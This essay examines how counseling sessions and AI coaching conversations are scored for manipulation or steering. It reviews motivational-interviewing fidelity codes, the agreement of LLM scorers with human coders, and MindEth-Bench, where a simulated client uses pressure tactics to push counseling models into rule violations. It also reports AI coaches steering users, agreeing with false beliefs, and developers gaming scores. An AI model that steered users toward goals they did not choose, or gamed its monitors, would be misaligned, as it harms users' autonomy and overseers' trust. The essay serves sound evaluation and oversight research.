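The best-known trial of giving counselors feedback on their recordings is by Miller, Yahne and colleagues, in *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (2004). They randomly assigned 140 licensed professionals who treated substance use disorders to one of five groups:

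- a two-day workshop
- the workshop plus written or spoken feedback on recorded sessions
- the workshop plus up to six coaching sessions by telephone
- the workshop with both feedback and coaching
- a waiting list, with a book and training videos to study alone

The four workshop groups improved more than the waiting-list group, and feedback, coaching or both produced further gains in skill. As in the Swedish study, clinicians' ratings of their own skill were unrelated to coders' scores of the recordings.

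Miller and colleagues asked clinicians to send in the session that reflected their best performance, so the trial probably shows what clinicians could do more than what they usually did. Letting clinicians choose the session makes sense in a study of whether people can learn a skill. It would be nearly useless as a safeguard, because a counselor could leave out the sessions that went wrong.

*Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) combined 21 training studies covering 987 practitioners. Training raised motivational interviewing (MI) skills by 0.76 standard deviations on average. Without further help, practitioners lost 0.30 standard deviations over the next six months, or roughly two-fifths of the gain. With feedback or coaching, they kept their skills (a change of +0.03). Three or four sessions over six months seemed to be enough.

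The six-month estimate of skill loss comes from only four groups, and about half of the studies did not assign people randomly. Practitioners also have to keep attending to maintain their skills. After training, skills rose slightly (0.12) in studies where few practitioners dropped out but fell by 0.29 in studies where many did.

Counselors' skills can improve and still fall short of proficiency. The Recovery Research Institute's *How Effective are Motivational Interview (MI) Trainings for Addiction?* summarizes a review in which only 2 of 12 training studies brought practitioners to "beginning proficiency", an older MITI threshold. Both studies continued to supervise and monitor practitioners well after the first training.

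It may also be easier to add new habits than to drop old ones. In an earlier study that Miller and colleagues describe, 22 probation counselors made 47% more MI-consistent remarks after a workshop. But they did not make significantly fewer inconsistent ones, such as confrontation, and their clients talked about change much as before.

If it continues long enough, feedback based on the MITI should therefore make counselors less likely to argue with clients and better at drawing out change talk and moving away from sustain talk. The counselor in the drinking example would lecture less about abstinence and use selective reflection more effectively. The client might find the sessions more pleasant and be even less likely to notice where they were heading.

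### Do higher scores mean better results?

On average, fidelity is weakly linked to clients' outcomes. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, pooled 36 studies of different psychotherapies. The correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was significantly different from zero. A correlation of 0.07 would explain about half of one percent of the variation in outcomes.

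Evidence is mixed on whether clients do better when therapists follow motivational interviewing (MI) more closely. Of the three studies in the Recovery Research Institute's summary that examined patients' outcomes, one found that patients had somewhat more drug-free test results when their therapists followed MI more closely and skilfully (a correlation of about 0.2), and the other two found no association. By contrast, Alcohol Treatment Guidelines' *Does MI Adherence Impact on Alcohol Outcomes?* describes a meta-analysis in which therapists who used a higher proportion of MI-consistent skills drew out more change talk, and their clients cut their drinking more.

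*Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use* (Hettema, Cockrell and colleagues, 2018) reviews other research on alcohol counseling. One analysis combined data from three trials and found no motivational interviewing (MI) skill that consistently predicted outcomes. Another analysis tested the expected sequence, in which a counselor's skill leads clients to speak in favor of changing ("change talk") and then to drink less. It supported this sequence only under some conditions, such as when therapists had more than three years' experience.

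They also describe a trial that tried to separate MI's direction from the rest of the method by comparing four sessions of ordinary MI, a version without the directional part, and no treatment. All three groups had similar outcomes. If ordinary MI had clearly done better, there would be a stronger case for tolerating selective reflection because it helps people. But since neither version did better than no treatment, the trial can't show whether the steering was unnecessary or whether these participants would have changed anyway.

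Counselors' skills may still matter even though fidelity is only weakly linked to outcome. Therapists in a trial usually receive similar training, so their scores may not differ enough to reveal an effect. Therapists may also work harder to follow the manual with clients who are doing badly. One scored segment is also a poor summary of a whole course of counseling. Alcohol Treatment Guidelines cites a study in which 57–94% of the variation in MI adherence was between sessions by the same provider.

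Scoring sessions protects clients from steering only if the scores show when counselors push goals their clients did not choose. Hardly any of this research examined whether they do, and better outcomes would not show who chose the goal.

### How often does anyone listen?

Scoring a recorded session is a more direct check on how a counselor influences a client than any other safeguard in licensed counseling. Someone other than the counselor listens to the actual replies and follows rules for recognizing persuasion and confrontation, though the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code has no rule about who chose the goal.

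Even researchers often don't score sessions thoroughly. Mertens and colleagues cite a finding that only 17% of MI studies assessed fidelity adequately. In their own trial, they recorded all sessions and scored a random 20%. Hettema and colleagues recorded and scored all 45 sessions in their study. Their coders could clearly distinguish MI from brief advice, in which a clinician openly recommended cutting down.

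Ordinary counselors probably rarely have a session scored, though there do not seem to be good figures on this. Beckman and colleagues write that evaluations of practitioners' competence rely largely on self-report. At the Swedish institutions, the usual group supervision included listening to parts of sessions that participants had picked themselves. American counselors working toward a license seldom use recordings in supervision, and listening to a recording does not necessarily involve scoring it.

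Scoring takes a lot of trained coders' time. Mertens and colleagues' raters had 40 hours of initial training, and the Karolinska coders had three times as much. In *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a trial with US veterans' health staff and military personnel, researchers mailed recordings on CDs to two outside consultants for scoring. If a counselor had 25 sessions a week, a coder would need more than eight hours to score 20 minutes of each, even without pausing the recordings. Clients would also have to agree to being recorded, and some would talk less freely.

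A clinic could instead score a few random sessions, which would be enough to follow a counselor's general skill but much less reliable for finding clients whom the counselor had steered. If a counselor pushes a personal goal in one session out of ten, a single random recording has a 10% chance of capturing such a session, and four recordings a year have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9^4) of capturing at least one. Even then, the coder would have to score the right 20 minutes of the session and know what the client had wanted.

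## Scoring the conversations of AI coaches

Human coders have time for only a few counseling sessions, but a language model can read every conversation that a text-based AI coach has. Large-scale scoring is already practical. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 1,573 psychotherapy sessions. Such scores would reveal steering only if the codes cover it and the model applies them well enough.

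### Automated coding before language models

Much of this work uses the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), an older and longer coding system related to the MITI. A MISC coder divides the conversation into single thoughts and labels each one, marking the client's as change talk, sustain talk or neither. This makes the MISC better than the MITI for finding selective reflection, because the coded transcript shows which of the client's remarks the counselor responded to.

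Early programs learned the codes from large sets of sessions that people had already labeled. Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) recount in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* that by 2016 such programs agreed fairly well with human coders on questions and affirmations but less well on reflections. *Observing Dialogue in Therapy* (2019) added forecasting and suggested that a program could alert therapists when a client voices change talk or sustain talk. Such an alert could help a counselor notice a neglected remark or steer more efficiently. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) describes a system that coded only the counselor's side and so could not have shown what the counselor left unanswered.

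Researchers can have a language model score conversations by describing the codes in a prompt, without labeled training data. *GPTCoach* (2024) did this for a chatbot that coaches people on physical activity. The scoring model classed 14.5% of the coach's remarks as inconsistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 22.9% for ordinary GPT-4. A company's instructions can therefore change a coach's behavior enough for an automated scorer to detect.

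### Agreement with human coders

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which allows for coders agreeing by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cardozo and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two certified human coders on 72 messages in Spanish. Facilitators wrote them to a chatbot playing an adolescent, as practice for a substance use prevention program.

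| Code | Two human coders | GPT-4.1 and coder 1 | GPT-4.1 and coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros for complex reflections show why simple percentages can mislead. Coder 1 found four complex reflections and GPT-4.1 found none, so they agreed on 68 of the 72 messages, or 94.4%. Someone who never used the label would have matched coder 1 just as often, so kappa is (0.944 − 0.944) / (1 − 0.944) = 0. Four cases are too few to judge the model by, and newer models may do better. The weakness still matters, because the meaning that a complex reflection adds can come from the helper rather than the client. Confrontation was even rarer. One human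 coder found a single instance, and neither the other coder nor GPT-4.1 agreed.

The coders also filled in a 21-item checklist for each of the two sessions. One item covered whether the goals and strategies came from the adolescent rather than the facilitator, which is close to the question missing from the MITI. Across the whole checklist, agreement was 0.67 between GPT-4.1 and one human coder, 0.26 between GPT-4.1 and the other, and 0.53 between the two humans. Most disagreements concerned risk assessment and the adolescent's confidence about changing, which is mildly encouraging for the item about goals. However, GPT-4.1 ticked 20 of the 21 items for the second session, while the humans ticked 16 and 17, and a scorer that ticks items too readily would be a poor check on who chose the goal.

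Larger tests have had similar results. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) introduced AutoMISC, a program that codes both sides of a conversation. On 821 utterances from a chatbot's sessions with smokers, the overall kappa was 0.68 for the chatbot's remarks and 0.67 for the smokers'. In a master's thesis on the same program, Ali (2025) divided the chatbot's remarks into 19 categories. AutoMISC chose the right category 70% of the time, but its macro F1 was only 0.42. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and the macro version gives every category equal weight. The program evidently did much worse on some of the less common categories. A safeguard may depend on detecting rare remarks such as confrontations, which a mostly polite coach will seldom make.

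*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its scorer's ratings had a correlation of 0.959 with the human consensus on motivational interviewing sessions. But language models wrote those sessions while playing novice, intermediate or expert counselors, and an exaggeratedly bad counselor is easy to tell from a good one. Thirteen of the 16 human raters came from an online panel that did not require counseling experience.

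An AI scorer can also rank sessions sensibly but give much lower scores than people do. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* compared AI and human ratings of 52 group sessions in Kenya. For covering the required content, supervisors gave an average of 6.14 and the AI gave 3.23. The supervisors may have been generous, or the AI may have missed things they heard. Either way, a regulator that based its pass mark on human scores and then used AI scoring could fail nearly everyone.

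### Language models take the MITI

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had people score language models. Working at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India, they asked ten models to write the counselor's replies in 96 transcripts about alcohol or tobacco. The researchers had composed the transcripts from training videos and their memories of clients. An addiction psychiatrist also wrote replies, with no time limit. Two trained coders then scored all the replies with the MITI without being told who had written them, but one coder was the psychiatrist, who might have recognized the human replies.

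All ten models reached the "fair" threshold on the overall ratings, and most did better. None made a remark that counted as confronting or as persuading without permission.

The three best models then wrote replies for 34 real sessions with 30 patients. Complex reflections made up 39% of the human expert's reflections and 96% of the models'. The MITI threshold for a "good" rating is 50%. The expert made 1.2 reflections per question, and each model made more than 2.8. In the researchers' ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7.

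Some of this advantage may come from the scoring. The psychiatrist's typical reply was 7 words long, while the models' ran from 27 to about 46. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" can be the most helpful reply, but it earns no credit on the MITI. Reflecting every remark in a full sentence earns a high score but might be tiring to listen to. Two other psychiatrists could not reliably tell the human transcripts from the AI ones. They were right 56% of the time, and answering "AI" every time would have made them right 67% of the time.

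The instructions that Jha and colleagues gave the models reveal more about steering than the scores do. Success meant more change talk and less sustain talk as the session went on. For summaries, the prompt included the instruction "You have to be selective in summarising, to highlight change talk", with a warning against sounding insincere by ignoring the other side. This is standard motivational interviewing, and it makes sense for patients who have come to an addiction clinic for help. But it also means that models instructed to steer had zero counts of persuasion and confrontation.

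The study's main limitation is that the clients could not respond to the models. At each step, the program gave the model the original transcript up to the client's latest remark, including the psychiatrist's replies, and asked for one reply. The model's own earlier replies were never included. In a real conversation, a client who says that the evening drink is the best part of the day might agree, object or go quiet if the model answers "It's more than you'd like". In the test, the client's next line was a response to what the psychiatrist had said.

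The scores therefore describe dozens of separate replies, each continuing a conversation that a human counselor had conducted up to that point. They can't show whether a model would keep returning to the harm of drinking after the client changed the subject, or whether the client would eventually give in. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate a full conversation.

AI coaches have scored lower in conversations with clients who could respond to them. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o talked with actors in 45-minute sessions and averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". A simpler prompt may explain part of the difference. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* also used responsive clients, played by two researchers in 30 complete conversations. But each client's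 profile specified a behavior to change, so the coach was never tested on a client whose goal differed from the assigned one.

### Fifteen turns of pressure

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) presents MindEth-Bench, a test that lets the conversation develop over up to 15 turns. One model plays the counselor, and another plays a client who tries to get the counselor to break a rule. The test has 1,058 scenarios in Chinese, covering 106 principles from Chinese mental health law and professional codes.

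The simulated client can use ten tactics, such as inventing a deadline, promising secrecy or calling the counselor the only one it can trust. Before each message, a search program tries up to 20 continuations and favors the tactics that have come closest to producing a violation. A third role, the judge, checks every reply, and the conversation ends at the first violation.

If N is the number of scenarios, F the number with any violation and F₁ the number with a violation in the first reply, then the share of conversations that started well and went wrong later is

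V_later = (F − F₁) / (N − F₁)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 7.47% of first replies and 31.00% of whole conversations, which works out to 79 and 328 of the 1,058 scenarios. Among the scenarios where its first reply broke no rule, it broke one in a later turn at a rate of (328 − 79) / (1,058 − 79) = 25.43%.

| Model | First reply | Whole conversation | Later, after a good first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
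| GPT-5.5 | 7.47% | 31.00% | 25.43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.04% | 51.98% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.51% | 55.77% | 44.35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.57% | 71.55% | 62.28% |
| SoulChat (built for emotional support) | 28.17% | 77.60% | 68.82% |
| ChatCounselor (built for counseling) | 66.73% | 94.14% | 82.39% |

The totals don't show whether pressure gradually makes the models more likely to fail, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail even if its risk per turn never rises. If GPT-5.5's later violations were spread evenly over the remaining 14 turns, the risk would be about 2% per turn, lower than for the first reply. Wang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that length causes the violations.

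The rates also depend on how the simulated client chooses its tactics. Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 31.0% of conversations when the client picked tactics at random, compared with roughly 56% when it used the search. Ordinary users don't plan 20 continuations ahead, so none of these figures estimates how often a model breaks rules in everyday use.

Whether a model could do this checking on a live service depends on how often it is wrong. Qwen3-32B judged the conversations and also played the client. Two experts independently reviewed 100 conversations, agreed on 92% of them (κ = 0.83), and then settled their differences. The judge matched their final verdicts 87.0% of the time. It caught 89.2% of the violations the experts found, and 90.6% of the violations it reported were real.

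Those percentages fit 58 violations correctly flagged, 7 missed, 6 clean conversations wrongly flagged and 29 correctly passed. The judge therefore wrongly flagged 17% of the clean conversations, which hardly matters in a test where most conversations contain a violation. But suppose only 20 of every 1,000 conversations on a real service contain one. The judge would catch about 18 of them and also flag about 168 of the 980 clean conversations, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Clinicians could still use the flags to decide what to read, since they would find violations about five times as often as in a random sample, but a regulator could not fairly fine a company based on the flags alone.

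Two groups of scenarios come closest to directive influence. In pooled results for the seven tested models with publicly downloadable weights, violations occurred in 69.71% of scenarios on fairness, respect, autonomy and well-being, and in 26.43% at the first reply. For professional boundaries and multiple relationships, the figures were 58.58% and 23.37%. The first group combines autonomy with other duties, such as equal treatment, so the rate for autonomy alone could be higher or lower.

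Wang and colleagues illustrate an autonomy violation with a client who wants to be told whether to end a relationship. The model first helps the client think it over, then gives in to pressure and recommends leaving. The recommendation steers the client, but the client demanded it. In the drinking example, nobody asks the coach to choose between stopping and cutting down. A model could resist all ten tactics and still steer a client who applied no pressure toward its own goal.

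### Ethics tests and expert readers

Other tests score single replies. For *PsychEthicsBench*, Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) turned 392 principles from Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists into 1,377 multiple-choice and 2,612 open-ended questions, which they used to test 14 fairly small models. An open-ended reply counted as ethical only if GPT-5-mini judged that it passed a basic quality check and broke none of eight kinds of rule.

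Qwen2.5-14B gave ethical replies 84.8% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. A version that other developers had trained further for mental health work did so 64.9% of the time. Most of the specialized models also scored lower on the multiple-choice questions than the models they were built from. A coach advertised as trained in therapy will therefore not necessarily behave better, and the MindEth-Bench results for SoulChat and ChatCounselor are consistent with this.

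A high score on multiple-choice questions about the rules did not ensure ethical replies either. Meditron3-14B, a medical model, scored highest, at about 81%, but only 69.1% of its open-ended replies were ethical. Refusal rates were also a poor guide to ethical behavior. Llama3-8B refused in 37.9% of cases, the highest rate and more than twice that of Qwen2.5-14B, but it was ethical in only 59.9%.

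The eight kinds of rule cover, among other things, conflicts of interest, false credentials and breaches of confidentiality. Coercion and manipulation fall under a general heading for misconduct. None of the eight covers whether a reply serves the client's goal, which would be hard to judge from single replies.

Human readers can notice problems that no rubric lists. For a study that Brown University announced in 2025, Iftikhar's team watched seven peer counselors trained in cognitive behavioral therapy use versions of GPT, Claude and Llama as therapists. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed simulated chats based on real counseling conversations. The team identified 15 ethical risks in five groups. Some directly concern steering the user, such as dominating the conversation and recommending the same solution to everyone. Others involve deferring too much to the user, such as agreeing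 with false beliefs. The list doesn't show how common each risk is, but it gives automated scorers more to look for. The team, which included clinical experts, needed more than a year to produce it.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) provides quantitative data on ordinary advice-giving. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to two scripted clients, one caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents and the other depressed and socially anxious. Chatbots (May 2024 versions) received the same messages.

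| Average over both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Requests to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists, who found the chatbots' tone too directive. One therapist compared it to a trainee's. But the chatbots also wrote far more, and per thousand words they made about 5 suggestions while the therapists made nearly 8. The therapists also asked for more detail roughly seven times as often per word. This difference in asking may matter more than the difference in advice, because a helper who doesn't ask what the client wants has to guess.

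A chatbot could make fewer suggestions and still steer its users just as much. One therapist in Scholich's study preferred questions because people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach themselves. Motivational interviewing relies on the same idea. A chatbot that learned to ask "What worries you about the drinking?" every evening would look much less directive in Scholich's table and might change more minds.

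### Adding the user's goal to the score

As with the MITI, scorers can't use any of these scores to distinguish good coaching from steering unless they know what the user wanted. An AI coach could ask the user about this at the start, record the answer, and ask again from time to time.

The scorer could then compare how often the coach takes up each side. Suppose that over a month a user makes 40 remarks about the harm of drinking and 40 about its pleasures, and the coach reflects 30 of the first kind and 3 of the second:

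Response gap = 30/40 − 3/40 = 75% − 7.5% = 67.5 percentage points

Dividing by the number of remarks keeps a coach from getting a bad score just for following a user who talks mostly about harm. A gap of 67 points is motivational interviewing working as intended if the user came to stop drinking, but it reflects the coach's preference if the user was undecided. If the average gap is the same for both kinds of user, the coach is ignoring what users said they wanted.

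Programs such as AutoMISC already label change talk and sustain talk, so this can be done now. Random labeling mistakes would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. Like the MITI, the measure can't distinguish stopping from cutting down, so the scorer would also need to check how the coach responded to remarks such as "I could live with two a night". Users can change their minds for good reasons, so the scorer should look more closely at the weeks before a new goal but not automatically count the change against the coach.

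### Access to the logs

The company that runs an AI coach has the transcripts, and it can also choose the scorer, the pass mark and what to publish. Small choices about scoring make a large difference. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) reports that two AI judges at first agreed poorly on whether a counselor's reply kept to the goal (κ = 0.33). Agreement rose to 0.60 after the judges had to quote the words that showed the reply kept to the goal. A company could try several wordings of the judges' instructions and report the results from the one that made its coach look best.

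An outside auditor would need to draw conversations at random, for the same reason that a counselor should not pick which session a coder hears. The auditor would also need the users' recorded goals, the coach's instructions and the model version that produced each reply. Using simulated users would make private logs unnecessary, but they may not behave like real users.

Privacy is the strongest argument against scoring every conversation. People tell AI coaches about their drinking, marriages and worst thoughts, and scoring would expose all of it to a second system. Cardozo and colleagues removed names before sending messages to OpenAI, whose terms barred it from training on them. These protections are reasonable for 72 practice messages to a chatbot, but not enough for a year of someone's real conversations.

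A company could run the scorer on the servers where the logs are stored and give the auditor only the totals. Clinicians would read a small sample of conversations from users who had agreed. This protects users' privacy fairly well, but the auditor would have to trust the company's totals or be able to rerun the scorer on the company's servers. Users who decline might also differ from those who agree, perhaps because they have more to hide from an employer or a spouse.

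### Training to the score

Developers will train their coaches to do well on any score that affects sales or a license. Chen, Shen and Tang tested how such training affects three small open models. These models confronted the client in 24% to 60% of their replies to sustain talk. Jha and colleagues found no confrontation, but they used a much longer prompt and mostly larger models, and Chen's team also counted lecturing and uninvited advice as confrontation.

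The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected replies were confrontational. An AI judge then compared each trained model with its original version on attunement (respecting the client's position) and goal persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client was considering). A result of 50% would mean no difference.

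Attunement improved in two of the three models, which won 61% and 55% of comparisons. Goal persistence got worse in all three, which won 38% to 40%. When the researchers loosened the setting that holds a model close to its original, one model's win rate on persistence fell to 26%. With no training, just an instruction to respect resistance, that model won 81% of comparisons on attunement and showed no clear loss of persistence.

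In one exchange, a client says that they don't drink quickly and have five or six beers over a whole evening. The original model replies that this could still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The trained model calls the client's remark a good point and drops the concern. That reply is worse for a client who came to drink less, although it would score better on a count of confrontations. It might be an improvement for someone who was content with their drinking and came about something else.

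Chen and colleagues treat persistence as legitimate in motivational interviewing because the client chose the goal, and they do not assume that their results apply where a system imposes the goal. People also find persistence hard to score. Three coders with counseling training barely agreed on it (κ = 0.13), partly because one of them gave high scores to pushiness.

Chen's team used unrelated model families to write replies, label the training data and judge the results, so that no model judged its own output. An auditor could fairly easily do the same and also keep some measures out of training. The response gap would be a good one to keep out, because a developer who trained on it could shrink it by having the coach repeat both halves of every sentence, even to a user who had already decided to quit.

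## Duties to refer and to hand over care

Supervision and scoring can correct a counselor who keeps seeing the same client, but sometimes the client needs a different helper. Counselors have a duty to refer when a problem is beyond their competence, to end counseling that isn't helping, and to act when someone is in danger.

| Situation | American Counseling Association (ACA) | American Psychological Association (APA) |
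|---|---|---|
| The helper lacks the competence | Do not start or continue. Suggest alternatives, and end the relationship even if the client declines them. | Get the necessary training or supervision, or refer. Exceptions cover emergencies and places without suitable care. |
| The work is not helping | End it once the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit or is coming to harm. | End it on the same three grounds, and usually suggest other providers first. |
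| Someone is in danger | Break confidentiality when this is necessary to protect the client or an identified person from serious and foreseeable harm. | Disclose without consent only where the law requires it, or allows it for purposes such as protecting someone from harm. |

The counselors' rules come from the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, adopted in 2014. The association planned to put a revised code to its governing board in fall 2026, according to NBCC's *Understanding the upcoming changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). A draft from the association keeps the duties in the table almost unchanged. The psychologists' rules have applied since 2017. APA's August 2026 convention listing, *Ethics Committee Presents*, includes a session on a draft revision.

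The psychologists' exception for places without suitable care resembles a common argument for AI coaches, that many users have nobody else to turn to. But the exception covers only psychologists with closely related training, and they must make a reasonable effort to gain the knowledge they lack.

### How a referral affects steering

A referral can interrupt steering, although none of these duties is mainly about that. Suppose the counselor in the drinking example has spent two months reflecting only the client's reasons to stop. A new counselor might ask what the client wants and learn that the goal was always two drinks a night. The client would also no longer have the first counselor to please.

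The first counselor can still influence the client's care after a referral. If the referral letter says the client "has decided to stop drinking", the new counselor may never ask the client whether that is true. The first counselor may also choose a program that accepts only people who want to abstain. The American Counseling Association bans commissions for referrals and restricts counselors from sending an employer's clients to their own private practices. Those rules address financial reasons for choosing a particular recipient, but a counselor's sincere belief in abstinence can also influence the choice.

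The duty to end counseling also depends on whose goal counts. A client who has gone from four drinks a night to two and is content no longer needs help, but a counselor aiming for abstinence would think the job was half done and might keep booking sessions. The American Counseling Association's draft requires counselors and clients to write and review the counseling plan together. This would help if the plan recorded the client's goal before the counselor began to influence it.

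### Ward v. Wilbanks

A counselor can also use a referral to avoid a client. Julea Ward, a counseling student at Eastern Michigan University, believed that her Christian faith forbade her to affirm same-sex relationships. In 2009, during her first course with real clients, she read in a file that her next client wanted help with such a relationship. She asked whether to see him and refer him only if the session required her to affirm the relationship, or to have someone else see him from the start. Her supervisor reassigned the client. The university then expelled Ward for imposing her values and for discrimination.

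Ward sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear the case. Judge Jeffrey Sutton (2012), in *Julea Ward v. Roy Wilbanks, et al*, pointed out that the ACA's code at the time let counselors refer clients they could not help and decline to work with terminally ill clients who wanted to discuss ending their lives. One of the program's textbooks cited a finding that about 40% of counselors had referred clients because of conflicting values about sexual practices. Several professors said a student could refer a client who wanted conversion therapy.

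Sutton thought Ward had asked for the referral to avoid imposing her values. He contrasted her with Jennifer Keeton, a student in Georgia who intended to tell gay clients that their behavior was wrong and try to change it. Another appeals court had sided with Keeton's university. Sutton did not rule that Ward should win, because a jury might have believed her university's claim that it barred all referrals during the course. FIRE's *After Sixth Circuit Loss, Eastern Michigan U Settles with Expelled Counseling Student* reports that the university later paid Ward $75,000 to settle.

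In 2014, the American Counseling Association (ACA) barred counselors from referring clients "based solely on" the counselor's own values and removed the exception for terminally ill clients. In the ACA's *A living document of ethical guidance* (2014), Richard Watts, who helped revise the code, said the revision group worried that "competence was functioning as a smoke screen." The group's chair, Perry Francis, had sat on the committee that expelled Ward.

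Sutton's argument is fairly strong for the client in Ward's case, who never learned about the referral and may have got a better counselor. The case would have been different if Ward had waited until the fifth session, after the client had told her about his relationship, and then said she could not continue. He could easily have taken that as a judgment on the relationship, from someone he had learned to trust. Clients in a small town may also have no other counselor.

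But the 2014 rule keeps clients with counselors who strongly disagree with their goals. Those counselors must seek training where they risk imposing their values, and the rule provides no way to check whether the training worked. In the drinking example, many counselors could truthfully say either that they find moderation morally weak, which alone doesn't permit a referral, or that they lack the skills to teach moderate drinking, which requires one.

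### Noticing that counseling is failing

Counselors can't end unhelpful counseling unless they notice that it isn't helping. The American Counseling Association requires them to monitor their own effectiveness continually and to take reasonable steps to have peers review it. Counselors don't seem to be good at judging their own effectiveness without help.

In a study published in 2005, Corinne Hannan, Michael Lambert and colleagues asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would end treatment worse than they began, and told them to expect about 8%. The therapists named three clients. Forty got worse, including only one of the three. The therapists may have been reluctant to write down that they were failing someone, but a duty to refer requires them to overcome the same reluctance.

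Routine outcome monitoring is meant to help counselors notice when a client isn't progressing as expected. The client fills in a short questionnaire before each session, and a program compares the scores with the usual progress of clients who started at a similar level. If the client falls well behind, the program alerts the counselor, who can change the approach, consult a colleague or refer the client.

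Kim de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies of this kind of feedback in 2021 and found that it improved symptoms by about 0.15 standard deviations. The benefit was about the same for clients who had fallen behind, even though the alerts are meant for them. The gain is small, but the questionnaires take only a few minutes.

The usual questionnaires cover distress and daily functioning, so they can show that a client is getting worse but not that the counselor has been pursuing the wrong goal. The counselor also decides what an alert means, and one who believes in abstinence might conclude that cutting down has failed and press harder for stopping. It would help to also ask clients whether the sessions are still about what they want, and to send their answers to a supervisor as well as the counselor.

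### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In October 1969, Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' lawsuit, he had told his psychologist at a University of California hospital in August that he would kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and the psychologist wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return the letter and ordered no further action to confine Poddar, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

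In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that the parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom a patient had killed, could sue his therapists for failing to warn. Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

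The American Psychiatric Association and other groups objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner answered that the law requires only ordinary professional skill, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. He accepted that some warnings would prove unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save. He also rejected the argument that the duty would destroy the confidentiality that therapy depends on.

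Most US states now require or permit therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. Buckner and Firestone (2000) recall in *Where the Public Peril Begins* that many observers at first expected courts outside California not to follow the *Tarasoff* decision.

Acting on this duty is among the most directive things a counselor can do, because it overrides what the client wants, but it is mostly done openly. The American Counseling Association tells counselors to inform clients before a disclosure where possible, involve them in the decision and reveal only what is essential. The danger must also be serious and foreseeable, so a counselor can't call a client's spouse merely because the counselor thinks two drinks a night is too many.

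The police in the Tarasoff case knew about the threat, but after they released Poddar, no one was looking after him or protecting Tarasoff. The main weakness of the crisis rules for chatbots is the same gap between notifying someone and having that person take over.

### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 on January 1, 2026. Both cover systems that simulate a continuing, humanlike relationship. Such laws might well cover a drinking coach that remembers last night's conversation and asks how the user feels about it, even in a state that does not ban AI therapy.

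New York requires an operator to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general enforces the law. California requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis line or text service. The company must publish the protocol on its website and, starting in July 2027, report each year how many of these referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue.

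Other states, including Rhode Island, have since passed companion chatbot laws.

A company can comply with the referral requirements in New York and California by showing a crisis line's telephone number. California's annual count will record how often companies displayed one, but not how many people called or whether anyone answered. A high count could mean that a company detects crises well, or that its system often mistakes figures of speech for signs of crisis.

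The laws are still useful because a person in crisis may not know whom to call, and a timely prompt takes almost no effort to provide. But they cover only the duty concerning danger, mainly danger to the user. Neither law requires a company to refer a user whose problem is beyond the system's competence, or to stop coaching someone who is not improving.

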